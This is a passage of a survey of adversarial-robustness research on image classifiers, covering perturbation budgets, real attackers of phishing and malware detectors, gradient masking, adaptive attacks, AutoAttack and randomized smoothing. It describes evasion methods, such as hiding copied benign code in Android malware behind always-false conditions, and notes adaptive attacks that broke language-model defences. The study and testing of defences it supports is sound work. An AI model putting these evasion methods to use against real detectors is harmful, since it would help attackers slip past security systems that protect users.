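Tramèr and colleagues attacked classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits to test whether robust models ignore meaningful changes. An ordinary attack changes the model's answer but not the true label. They instead looked for changes within the budget that alter the true label but not the model's answer, which they call invariance adversarial examples.

For each digit, their program found the most similar training image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts to improve the match. It then altered the digit towards that image as far as the budget permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with an equal number of unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

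| Images | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 0% |
| Program, ℓ0 (about 26 of 784 pixels changed in successful cases) | 55% |
| Program, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 26% |
| Program, ℓ∞ budget 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ budget 0.4 | 88% |

These ℓ∞ budgets are at least about ten times as large as 8/255, but researchers commonly used 0.3 for MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. The results by hand suggest that at 0.4 a person can change the meaning of almost any digit, so the program's lower success rate mostly reflects the program's own limits.

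Tramèr and colleagues then ran classifiers on the program's successful alterations. At 0.3, an undefended network gave the new human label 33% of the time, while a network trained for that budget with Mądry and colleagues' method never did. At 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the images, while a defence called Binary-ABS, with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that budget, agreed on 8%. The samples are small, with only 21 digits at 0.3 whose agreed label the program changed, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but every robust model did worse than the undefended one.

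One model had certified robustness, meaning its developers had proved that it gives the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On 100 of the program's images, including ones that people hadn't relabelled, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the images altered by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the model's label stays the same, and at this budget the correct label often changes.

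### Why training for robustness can teach a model to ignore the label

Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to explain how such a model can also do well on ordinary test digits. The task can be illustrated with two features. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label, agreeing with it 50.5% of the time in the world at large. But the people who collected the dataset left out unusual cases, so in the dataset the second feature agrees with the label 95% of the time.

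Suppose a developer trains for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99. An attacker can move the first feature from +0.5 to −0.49, so a classifier that relies on it fails on every input. The attacker can only move the second feature from +1 to +0.01, which doesn't change its sign. A classifier that uses the second feature alone therefore has a robust accuracy of 95% on this dataset, and adversarial training will favour it. But this classifier's output doesn't depend on the feature that determines the label, and outside the dataset it is right about half the time.

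Something like this seems to happen with real digits. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and it remains one under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. It is presumably a much weaker sign when people write in different sizes and with different pens.

Choosing a smaller budget helps, but perhaps not enough. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. The networks agreed with people on the relabelled digits less often as the training budget rose, and at budgets under 0.1 they already agreed less often than the undefended network. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

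It is less clear how much this trade-off matters for ordinary photographs. The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large budgets, and they expected the trade-off to appear on other tasks as methods improved. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 probably leaves the true labels of most images unchanged, so stability and correctness should conflict less often there.

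### Budgets that depend on direction and input

If the direction of a change affects whether it is harmless, the budget could take direction into account as well as size. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the norm with a threat function $d(x,\delta)$, which measures how close a change $\delta$ comes to altering the true label of a particular input $x$. The attacker may use any change with $d(x,\delta)\le\epsilon$. A norm is the special case in which $d$ depends only on the size of $\delta$ and not on $x$.

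Their threat function, called Projected Displacement, uses unsafe directions. A direction $u$ is unsafe at $x$ if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let $g(x,u)$ be the distance along $u$ at which this first happens. Then

$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)},$$

where $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is how far the change moves the input in direction $u$, and the outer maximum runs over all unsafe directions. A change that goes straight to the boundary has a threat of at least 1. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier is robust at a threshold of 1, so a developer who asks for robustness at that level never asks for a wrong answer.

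Computing $g$ exactly requires knowing the true label of every possible input, so in practice the researchers take 50 representative training images from each of the other classes, treat the direction from $x$ to each image as unsafe, and set $g$ in that direction to half the distance to the image. For example, suppose an input has two features and lies at (0, 0), and the examples from other classes lie at (4, 0) and (0, 10). Then $g$ is 2 in the direction of the first example and 5 in the direction of the second. A change of (3, 0) has a threat of 1.5, a change of (0, 3) has a threat of 0.6, and a change of (−3, 0) has a threat of 0, although all three have the same size in every $\ell_p$ norm.

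On ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues compared 150 kinds of harmless corruption, such as blur, noise and compression at five levels of severity, with unsafe changes that turn one photograph into another from a different class. Some harmless corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ as the unsafe changes, so any ℓ∞ budget that excluded the unsafe changes also excluded many harmless ones. A threshold on their new threat function, Projected Displacement, could exclude the unsafe changes and admit most of the corruptions. DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned on human judgements, could do this too, but attackers can fool measures of that type, and it is harder to project onto the sets they define. Projected Displacement gives convex sets, so PGD can use them with little modification.

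The threat function allows large harmless changes, which is real progress on the problem of budgets that are too small. The evidence that it also helps with budgets that are too large is weaker, because swapping one whole photograph for another is a crude way to change a label. Testing the function on minimal edits, like the digits altered by hand, would be more informative.

The researchers also re-tested six robust ImageNet classifiers at 16/255, permitting only changes that also met a limit on the new threat. The best classifier's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. Another, XCiT-L12, rose from 4% to 17% and overtook a classifier that had been slightly ahead of it. Some increase was to be expected because the attacker had fewer changes to choose from. But the higher figures may also partly reflect a weaker attack, because the researchers ran a standard ℓ∞ attack and then moved its result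 into the permitted set, instead of searching within that set.

### A total limit and a limit on each value

Work on a different kind of budget shows how much that can matter. An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but not how the attacker distributes it. With a total of 4 on CIFAR-10, an attacker could switch four values from one extreme to the other, leaving conspicuous dots, or spread the change thinly. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, add a cap $c$ on each value to the total budget $B$:

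$$\|\delta\|_1\le B,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le c,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^D.$$

The last condition keeps all $D$ values of the altered image in the valid range. At $c=1$ the cap has no effect. With $B=4$ and $c=8/255$, the attacker must change at least 128 values to use the whole budget.

Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinary classifier and dataset, capping each change at 32/255 or lower preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' original success, while the median size of the largest single change fell by 80%. Ruling out conspicuous dots therefore gives an ordinary classifier little protection. The tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of an attack's success ranged from 2/255 to 32/255, and it varied more for adversarially trained classifiers, so there is no standard cap to recommend.

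The attacks remained successful only if they stayed within the cap while searching. When Shirian and colleagues ran the attack without a cap and clipped the result, the success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower. This is a good reason to treat the re-tested ImageNet figures as upper limits, although we can't tell from this result how far off they are, because the permitted sets are different.

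Tightening a cap on perturbation size can't make the best possible attack stronger, because every change that meets the tighter cap also meets the looser one. Yet one attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeded more often with a cap of 4/255 (67.3%) than without a cap (63.5%), evidently because the smaller set of allowed changes was easier to search.

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, compared different ways of searching the same set of permitted perturbations. They limited the average change to 4/255 per value and gave each pixel its own cap of around 12/255, so the attacker could push only about a third of the values to their caps. On CIFAR-10 this allows a total change of about 48, twelve times the ℓ1 budget of 4 in the other study. Their attack used the gradient on the unaltered image to estimate which pixels the classifier was most sensitive to, and favoured changing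 those. It beat the best of three comparable attacks on all ten robust classifiers tested, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. The largest gain was on an ImageNet classifier, where the success rate rose from 37.2% to 54.9% under the same budget and caps. In a separate comparison, an existing attack designed for ℓ1 budgets was stronger than theirs.

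## Do real attackers make small changes?

A budget of 8/255 describes an attacker who starts with a picture someone else chose and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked who would attack a real system under such restrictions. They found well over fifty papers that proposed defences against small changes, gave security as the reason, and assumed that the attacker starts from a random example and may change it by at most $\epsilon$ in some norm. They concluded that most of these papers had studied "toy games" with no connection to any specific security problem. They exempted some older research, including work on spam that limited the number of changes but gave a realistic reason for the limit.

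Their own classification depends on whether the attacker can choose the starting point and on what has to be true of the finished input.

| What the attacker may submit | Starting point | Condition on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | People can't tell it from the original | No convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The content survives | A pirated broadcast |
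| Non-suspicious input | Free | It looks like a real input | A banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching |
| Content-constrained input | Free | It carries some required content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Free | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past a copyright filter. Viewers want to see the match, so they will put up with cropping, a large border or a recording of a television screen, all of which pirates have tried. Small norm budgets exclude these changes. They can even exclude shifting the picture sideways by one pixel, which few viewers would notice but which is a large change in any of the usual norms.

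Similarly, a troll trying to get an objectionable image past a social network's content filter can make obvious edits, or try a different image if one fails. Robustness around a fixed set of starting images is therefore a poor measure of how well the filter would stop this attacker.

The most common example in the defence papers was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows them over. Likewise, people may review the pictures from traffic cameras, so a driver who wants to avoid the cameras would do better with a spray that overexposes photographs of the number plate than with a subtle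 pattern that fools only the software.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could detect, and found none. A subtle change often helps the attacker, for instance by making the attack easier to deny, but an attacker whose subtle change fails can usually try a more obvious one.

### Attacks that ignore the budget

An attacker can also change nothing and submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It works against any model that makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, and many defences against small changes increase the number of such mistakes.

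Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the leading defence for handwritten digits, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Nobody had broken it within that budget. Gilmer and colleagues instead changed the background as much as they liked, but left every pixel within a distance of two from the pen strokes unchanged. The digits remained legible, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked well. This required no knowledge of the network, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

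Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of its argument. His co-authors held that a model with more errors on ordinary inputs should be easier to attack. In a separate passage, Goodfellow replied that the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces only a tiny share of all possible inputs, but those inputs very often cause errors in most undefended models.

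Goodfellow suggested weighting accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defence called adversarial logit pairing was a better choice than an undefended model only if attackers using a particular small-change method were present at least 7.1% of the time. How often such attackers appear in practice is an empirical question.

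### What attackers have been caught doing

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, a paper by academics and security practitioners, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 web pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers examined a small subset and found tricks that phishers had used for decades. (These were pages close to the decision boundary, so they don't directly show what gets past the detector unnoticed.)

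Their description of Facebook's spam detection shows how much else an attacker has to deal with. The system has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The early layers aim to stop attacks at scale, such as those that rely on many queries. Deep learning helps most in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also doesn't respond instantly, so spammers may not know which of their actions led to their detection.

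Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had reached similar conclusions in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), after testing deployed systems that had millions of users. They argued that most of the attackers who matter can't make tiny changes to a model's input, and aren't limited to them either. With full access to the systems, the team found that many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded at the first attempt.

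Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so the winners may well have spent more time even though they used fewer queries.

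Later evidence from phishing supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of well-known brands. They used about 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some phishers had removed the login form that a detector relied on, some had used logos resembling harmless ones, and others had changed a logo's colours or left it out. One fake Facebook page showed the name in capitals. Ji and colleagues also fooled detectors by making small, optimised changes to logos, but phishers could often evade them with simpler changes.

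*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila et al.) analyses messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and were then reported by their recipients. To study them, the researchers had to build a tool that could get past cloaking. Cloaking hides a phishing site's real content from automated visitors, so an attacker who successfully hides a page from the detector doesn't need to make subtle changes to it.

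Published collections of "real-world" attacks on machine learning need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It gives several reasons for discounting such cases, including that academics carried out the attack without malice, that success wouldn't have served a real attacker's goal, and that the defender could have prevented most of the harm without changing the model.

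None of this rules out gradient-based attacks, since a successful one might look like an ordinary mistake by the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues call for better forensic methods for this reason. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cited their finding that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

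Attackers can also look for small changes without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes close to the current file and keeps whichever works best. This is much like a gradient-based search but involves more guessing. There is fairly good evidence that most attackers caught so far preferred easy and often conspicuous changes. The evidence is much weaker for rare, skilled attackers, who would be the hardest to catch.

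### A changed program still has to run

A malware author can change a detector's input features only by editing the program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a classifier receives, from the problem space, which contains the actual programs, documents or messages.

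They ask anyone designing a problem-space attack to specify four things:

- **Available transformations:** the edits the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics:** what the object must still do, together with tests for it. Altered malware must still do its harm.
- **Plausibility:** what makes the object look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the automatic cleaning that the attack must survive, such as the removal of code that never runs.

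An edit that meets all four conditions often changes more features than the attacker intended. If the original object $z$ has features $x$, and the attacker wants to change them by $\delta$ using a sequence of edits $T$, the result is

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta+\eta,$$

where $\varphi$ is the procedure that computes the features and $\eta$ is the side effect of keeping the object valid.

Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 2 and flags any score above zero. The attacker adds a call to a popular map service, a feature with a weight of −3. The call only works if the app also requests access to the user's location, which has a weight of +2, so the score falls only to 1 and the detector still flags the app. If the attacker instead copies a block of code from a harmless app, adding ten features with a combined weight of −4, the score falls to −2 and the app evades detection. This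 attack changes ten features rather than two, but it may take no more work than adding the map call.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack succeeds within the constraints that real objects impose on the features. That condition isn't enough by itself, but they prove that it is enough if the attacker can also produce every permitted combination of feature changes exactly. This is usually possible for images and rarely for programs.

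They then attacked two Android malware detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features such as an app's permissions and web addresses. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, as early defenders of spam filters had tried to do. The attack copied working pieces of harmless apps into malware and put each piece behind a condition that was always false, so the copied code never ran. Analysis tools would struggle to recognise that the condition was always false.

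The researchers assumed an attacker who knew everything about the classifier. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and evaded both versions with every malicious app that their software could modify without crashing. Most modifications took less than 100 seconds, and none took more than about 33 minutes. Evading Sec-SVM, the hardened version, required changing more features. But measures of the finished apps' code differed little between the two sets, so counting changed features had made Sec-SVM look safer than it was.

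This attack only adds code, so a classifier whose malware score never falls when features are added would stop it. But Pierazzi and colleagues note that, on Windows malware, such classifiers raised many false alarms and detected 13% less on average.

### A contest without a budget

In the same year as Gilmer and colleagues' critique, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to test image classifiers without a perturbation budget. Defenders enter models that tell birds from bicycles, and attackers may submit any picture.

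Without a budget, nobody can assume that the original label still applies, so people have to judge every attack. In the contest, an attack succeeds if the model confidently gives one of the two possible answers and all the judges agree that the picture clearly shows the other. Attackers have the model's code and parameters. A model may decline to answer, but to qualify it has to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. One confident mistake is enough to break a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money. The organisers planned to hold a warm-up before the contest with three fixed attacks, one of which moved and rotated the picture.

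The rules avoid both problems with norm budgets, because they allow large harmless changes and exclude any picture whose content is unclear. But they are much less precise. Robust accuracy at 8/255 refers to a defined set of changes, while whether a model survives for 90 days depends on who tried to break it and how hard they tried. Brown and colleagues also chose an unusually easy case, birds and bicycles, because people can label almost any picture reliably. A panel would find it much harder to judge whether a piece of software is "clearly" malicious.

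### Small changes as a minimum test

In their guide to testing defences, Carlini and colleagues consider norm budgets useful, though they concede that these budgets are "highly limited" and don't match real threats well. Robustness to small changes doesn't imply robustness to a realistic attacker, but they argue that a model that fails against small changes will "almost certainly" fail against the attacker too. On this view, resisting small changes is a minimum test, with the advantage of being well defined.

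A model that fails a test with small changes is certain to fail against a real attacker who can make the same changes and find the ones that work. Someone pirating a boxing match can alter every pixel of the stream, so a filter that fails within a small budget also fails against a pirate who knows the filter well enough. A vandal at a stop sign, however, can't set the individual pixels that a car's camera records. A malware detector might fail only on combinations of features that no working program has. As Pierazzi and colleagues point out, a successful attack on the features is necessary for a real attack but doesn't guarantee one. A tester with full access may also find a change that an attacker with ten guesses would never find.

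Carlini and colleagues may have meant a looser argument, that a model which breaks under tiny changes is probably fragile in other ways. This seems right for images, but it is a generalisation from experience and needs checking for each kind of input. The budget also has to be small enough to preserve the true label. Otherwise a classifier can fail the test by giving the label that people would give, as it would on some of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered.

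Another hope is that making models robust to small changes will also help against realistic attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by training models on unrealistic attacks that take little compute, then attacking the models with realistic ones. The results differed sharply across three tasks.

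For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the unrealistic attack was PGD. None of its examples satisfied the basic arithmetic of real traffic, such as total bytes equalling the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Still, on one dataset, training on them raised accuracy under a realistic attack from 0% to 100%, as much as training on the realistic attack did.

For film reviews, the unrealistic attack replaced letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic one used synonyms. Training on the replaced letters raised accuracy under the synonym attack from 5% to 9%, while training on synonyms raised it to 18%. Using four times as many examples didn't close the gap. For Windows malware, training on the unrealistic examples gave little or no protection. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, 2022) reports a similar result for Android malware, where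 retraining on feature-space attacks helped less against attacks that changed the actual apps, and sometimes not at all.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the attacks changed the inputs. In the botnet and text tasks, the realistic and unrealistic attacks moved inputs in nearly the same direction and by broadly similar amounts. In the malware task, the unrealistic changes were much smaller and went in other directions. Unrealistic examples are tempting because they are faster to make (a PGD example took 0.002 seconds and a realistic malware example took 45), but a developer would have to compare the two kinds on a sample before relying on the unrealistic ones.

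### Security, reliability and comparison with people

Whether to study small changes also depends on why someone is measuring robustness. Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons: to stop an attacker, to test a system's worst-case behavior, and to measure how far models are from human abilities.

For security, the threat model should start from what a particular attacker wants, can do and is willing to spend, and it should cover the whole system. Eykholt and Ahmed (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that research has tended instead to let attackers bypass any protection outside the machine-learning model, so a defence has to be part of that model and almost perfect. Eykholt, like Evtimov, had worked on the road-sign stickers.

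For worst-case reliability, the permitted changes should be those that could really happen to the system, including large ones like a fallen sign or glare on a lens. The tester should use all the access available, with no limits on knowledge or queries, because the search is only a tool for finding failures. If a thorough search finds no failure among these changes, that is strong evidence that one won't occur by chance either.

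Comparing models with people requires changes that don't change people's answers, whether or not anyone would ever make them. Small norm budgets suit this purpose well. Carlini and colleagues note that models can outperform people on ordinary inputs and still drop to random guessing after changes that would hardly trouble a person. Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting much of the research on small changes as a contribution to machine learning, with no claim about security. Goodfellow and colleagues originally intended norm budgets as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems.

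## How is a robustness claim tested?

Suppose a developer claims that an image classifier has a robust accuracy of 60% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A tester attacks it on 100 images, and it misclassifies 40, counting any it gets wrong without an attack. Anyone can confirm those errors by running the classifier on the altered images, so its robust accuracy on these images is at most 60%. It may be lower, because a better attack might succeed on some of the other 60.

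If a classifier still labels 60 of 100 test images correctly after an attack, its robust accuracy on those images is at most 60%. If a proof shows that it labels 35 of them correctly under every permitted change, its robust accuracy is at least 35%. It is unknown whether the other 25 images can be attacked successfully. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a better proof could raise the lower bound. Most published figures for robust accuracy come from attacks, so they are upper bounds.

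An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the claim's stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence whose designers claim it withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An attacker who changes every value by just under 0.1 may fool it, but on a CIFAR-10 picture that change has an ℓ2 length of about 5.5. The result would suggest that the defence has limited use, but its designers never claimed it would stop such an attack. Likewise, Gilmer and colleagues drew lines across digits to fool a network trained to withstand small changes, but this did not refute what Mądry and colleagues had claimed for the network. A claim without a threat model can't be tested properly, because there is no standard for deciding which attacks count against it.

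### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient. A defence can therefore stop them by making the gradient useless, even if the budget still allows just as many harmful changes. This is called gradient masking, and it explains why many early defences falsely appeared robust.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attackers, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The study's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model each defence's paper had set.

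One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and the row stays the same until the value passes 0.7. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the row, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixel. The designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, which is about 8/255, and 80% when they added adversarial training.

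Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier as usual but replaced the encoding's step function with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 30% with it. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, without the encoding, kept 47% at the same budget. The encoding apparently made the network less robust because its designers had trained the network against an attack that was too weak.

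Randomness can also spoil the gradient. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. A gradient calculated for one random draw may be useless for the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws. The designers had called a similar attack "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. The averaged attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Very long calculations cause a third kind of masking. PixelDefend searched for a more natural-looking version of each picture before classifying it, and the gradient faded over the many steps of the search. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

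The two defences that didn't rely on masking both used adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce either one's accuracy under attack below what its designers had claimed.

Gradient masking leaves signs that a tester can look for. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and a white-box attack, which has full access to the model, should do at least as well as one without that access. Random guessing should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. A larger budget should lead to more successes, and with no limit on the budget the attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. If the results break one of these rules, the attack is weaker than it could be. The original tests of thermometer encoding showed one of these signs, as images made to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack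 left it at 80%.

### Attacks built for one defence

Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their whole evaluation checklist. They consider the adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, the most important part of any evaluation.

Researchers quickly took up the advice to test defences against adaptive attacks. Hardly any defence papers did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, most of which had already been tested against attacks described as adaptive. Most of the thirteen added no robustness over a baseline model. They were chosen from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for all defences.

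Many of the original tests reused an attack that had beaten another defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had the attack maximise the wrong quantity. Suppose a defence also rejects suspicious inputs, so the attacker must both cause a wrong label and avoid rejection. A tester might score each goal and maximise the total. A change that scores 10 for avoiding rejection and 0 for the label then beats one that scores 3 on each, even if only the second fools the system. Even a perfect search for the highest total could therefore select a change that fails.

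Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. No single strategy worked against all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The problem extends beyond image classifiers. In 2025, researchers used adaptive attacks to overcome twelve defences for language models. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero.

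### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If a good test takes skill and effort, a defence's score depends partly on who tested it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to set a minimum standard with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning:

- A version of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and goes back to the best point found so far. It tries to raise the cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
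- The same search with a different loss, aimed at each of nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which ignores gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries that return scores.

The different loss avoids a numerical problem. Suppose a classifier gives the right label a score of 10 and two wrong labels scores of 5 and 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy then contains a factor of about 0.007, which is small but usable. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, the classifier's answers stay the same, but the factor shrinks to about $10^{-217}$, which a computer will normally round to zero. The attack then stops changing the input, and the classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the right label's lead over the best wrong label by the gap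 between the highest and third-highest scores. That ratio is 5/10 before the multiplication and 500/1000 after it, so the multiplication doesn't affect the attack.

The choice of attack can greatly change the accuracy measured for a real model. One CIFAR-10 classifier kept 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but only 41.16% under the alternative. Another kept 89.48% under cross-entropy and 0% under the alternative.

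AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of its four attacks succeeds on it. This is stricter than reporting the best single attack. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, the classifier's robust accuracy is zero, not 50%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for every model but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for eight of those. AutoAttack is automatic and had no knowledge of the individual defences, which shows how weak the original tests were.

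RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack, also fixes the threat model. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and has a set perturbation budget for each dataset, so two entries on the same list face the same attacker. Anyone submitting a defence has to describe it in a public paper and share the trained model with the organisers, who run the attacks themselves. The organisers may temporarily list a model they haven't received, but they mark its result as unverified.

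RobustBench excluded three kinds of classifier: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness, and those that run an optimisation loop for each input. These features often make attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust, and there was no standard way to test classifiers that have them. A defence may therefore be missing from the leaderboard only because it is hard to test.

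Even for permitted models, the standard test, AutoAttack, can greatly overestimate robustness. One paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy for a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its output jump unpredictably. This defence was also one of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. AutoAttack reduced the figure to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done better than the gradient attacks, a sign of gradient masking, and reran it from 30 random starting points instead of one, which reduced the figure to 7.4%. AutoAttack now raises a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks, and the leaderboard also shows the lowest robust accuracy found by any outside test.

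The main benefit of standardising is that a difference between two entries is less likely to come from one team having attacked its own model too weakly. But a single score at a single budget leaves out a lot, including differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found, for example, that ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models did especially badly on deer. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that RobustBench, still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, has no ordinary models for comparison, so readers can't see how much accuracy the robust ones lost. Developers may also tune defences to AutoAttack, as they can with any fixed public test. A RobustBench score therefore seems useful for screening defences, but a poor substitute for an adaptive attack.

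### A proof that uses noise

The rule against randomness keeps out randomised smoothing, a method that can prove robustness for networks of almost any design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave its standard form. Take any classifier $f$, add random Gaussian noise to every value of the input, and see which label $f$ gives. Repeat this many times and return the most common label. In symbols, the smoothed classifier $g$ is

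$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label, or a number known to be below it, and let $p_B$ be the probability of the runner-up, or a number known to be above it. Then no change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

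can alter the answer of $g$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2.33 for 0.99. In practice people usually set $p_B=1-p_A$, which simplifies the formula to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

With noise of $\sigma=0.5$ and a top-label probability of at least 0.99, the radius is $0.5\times2.33$, or about 1.16. That is more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

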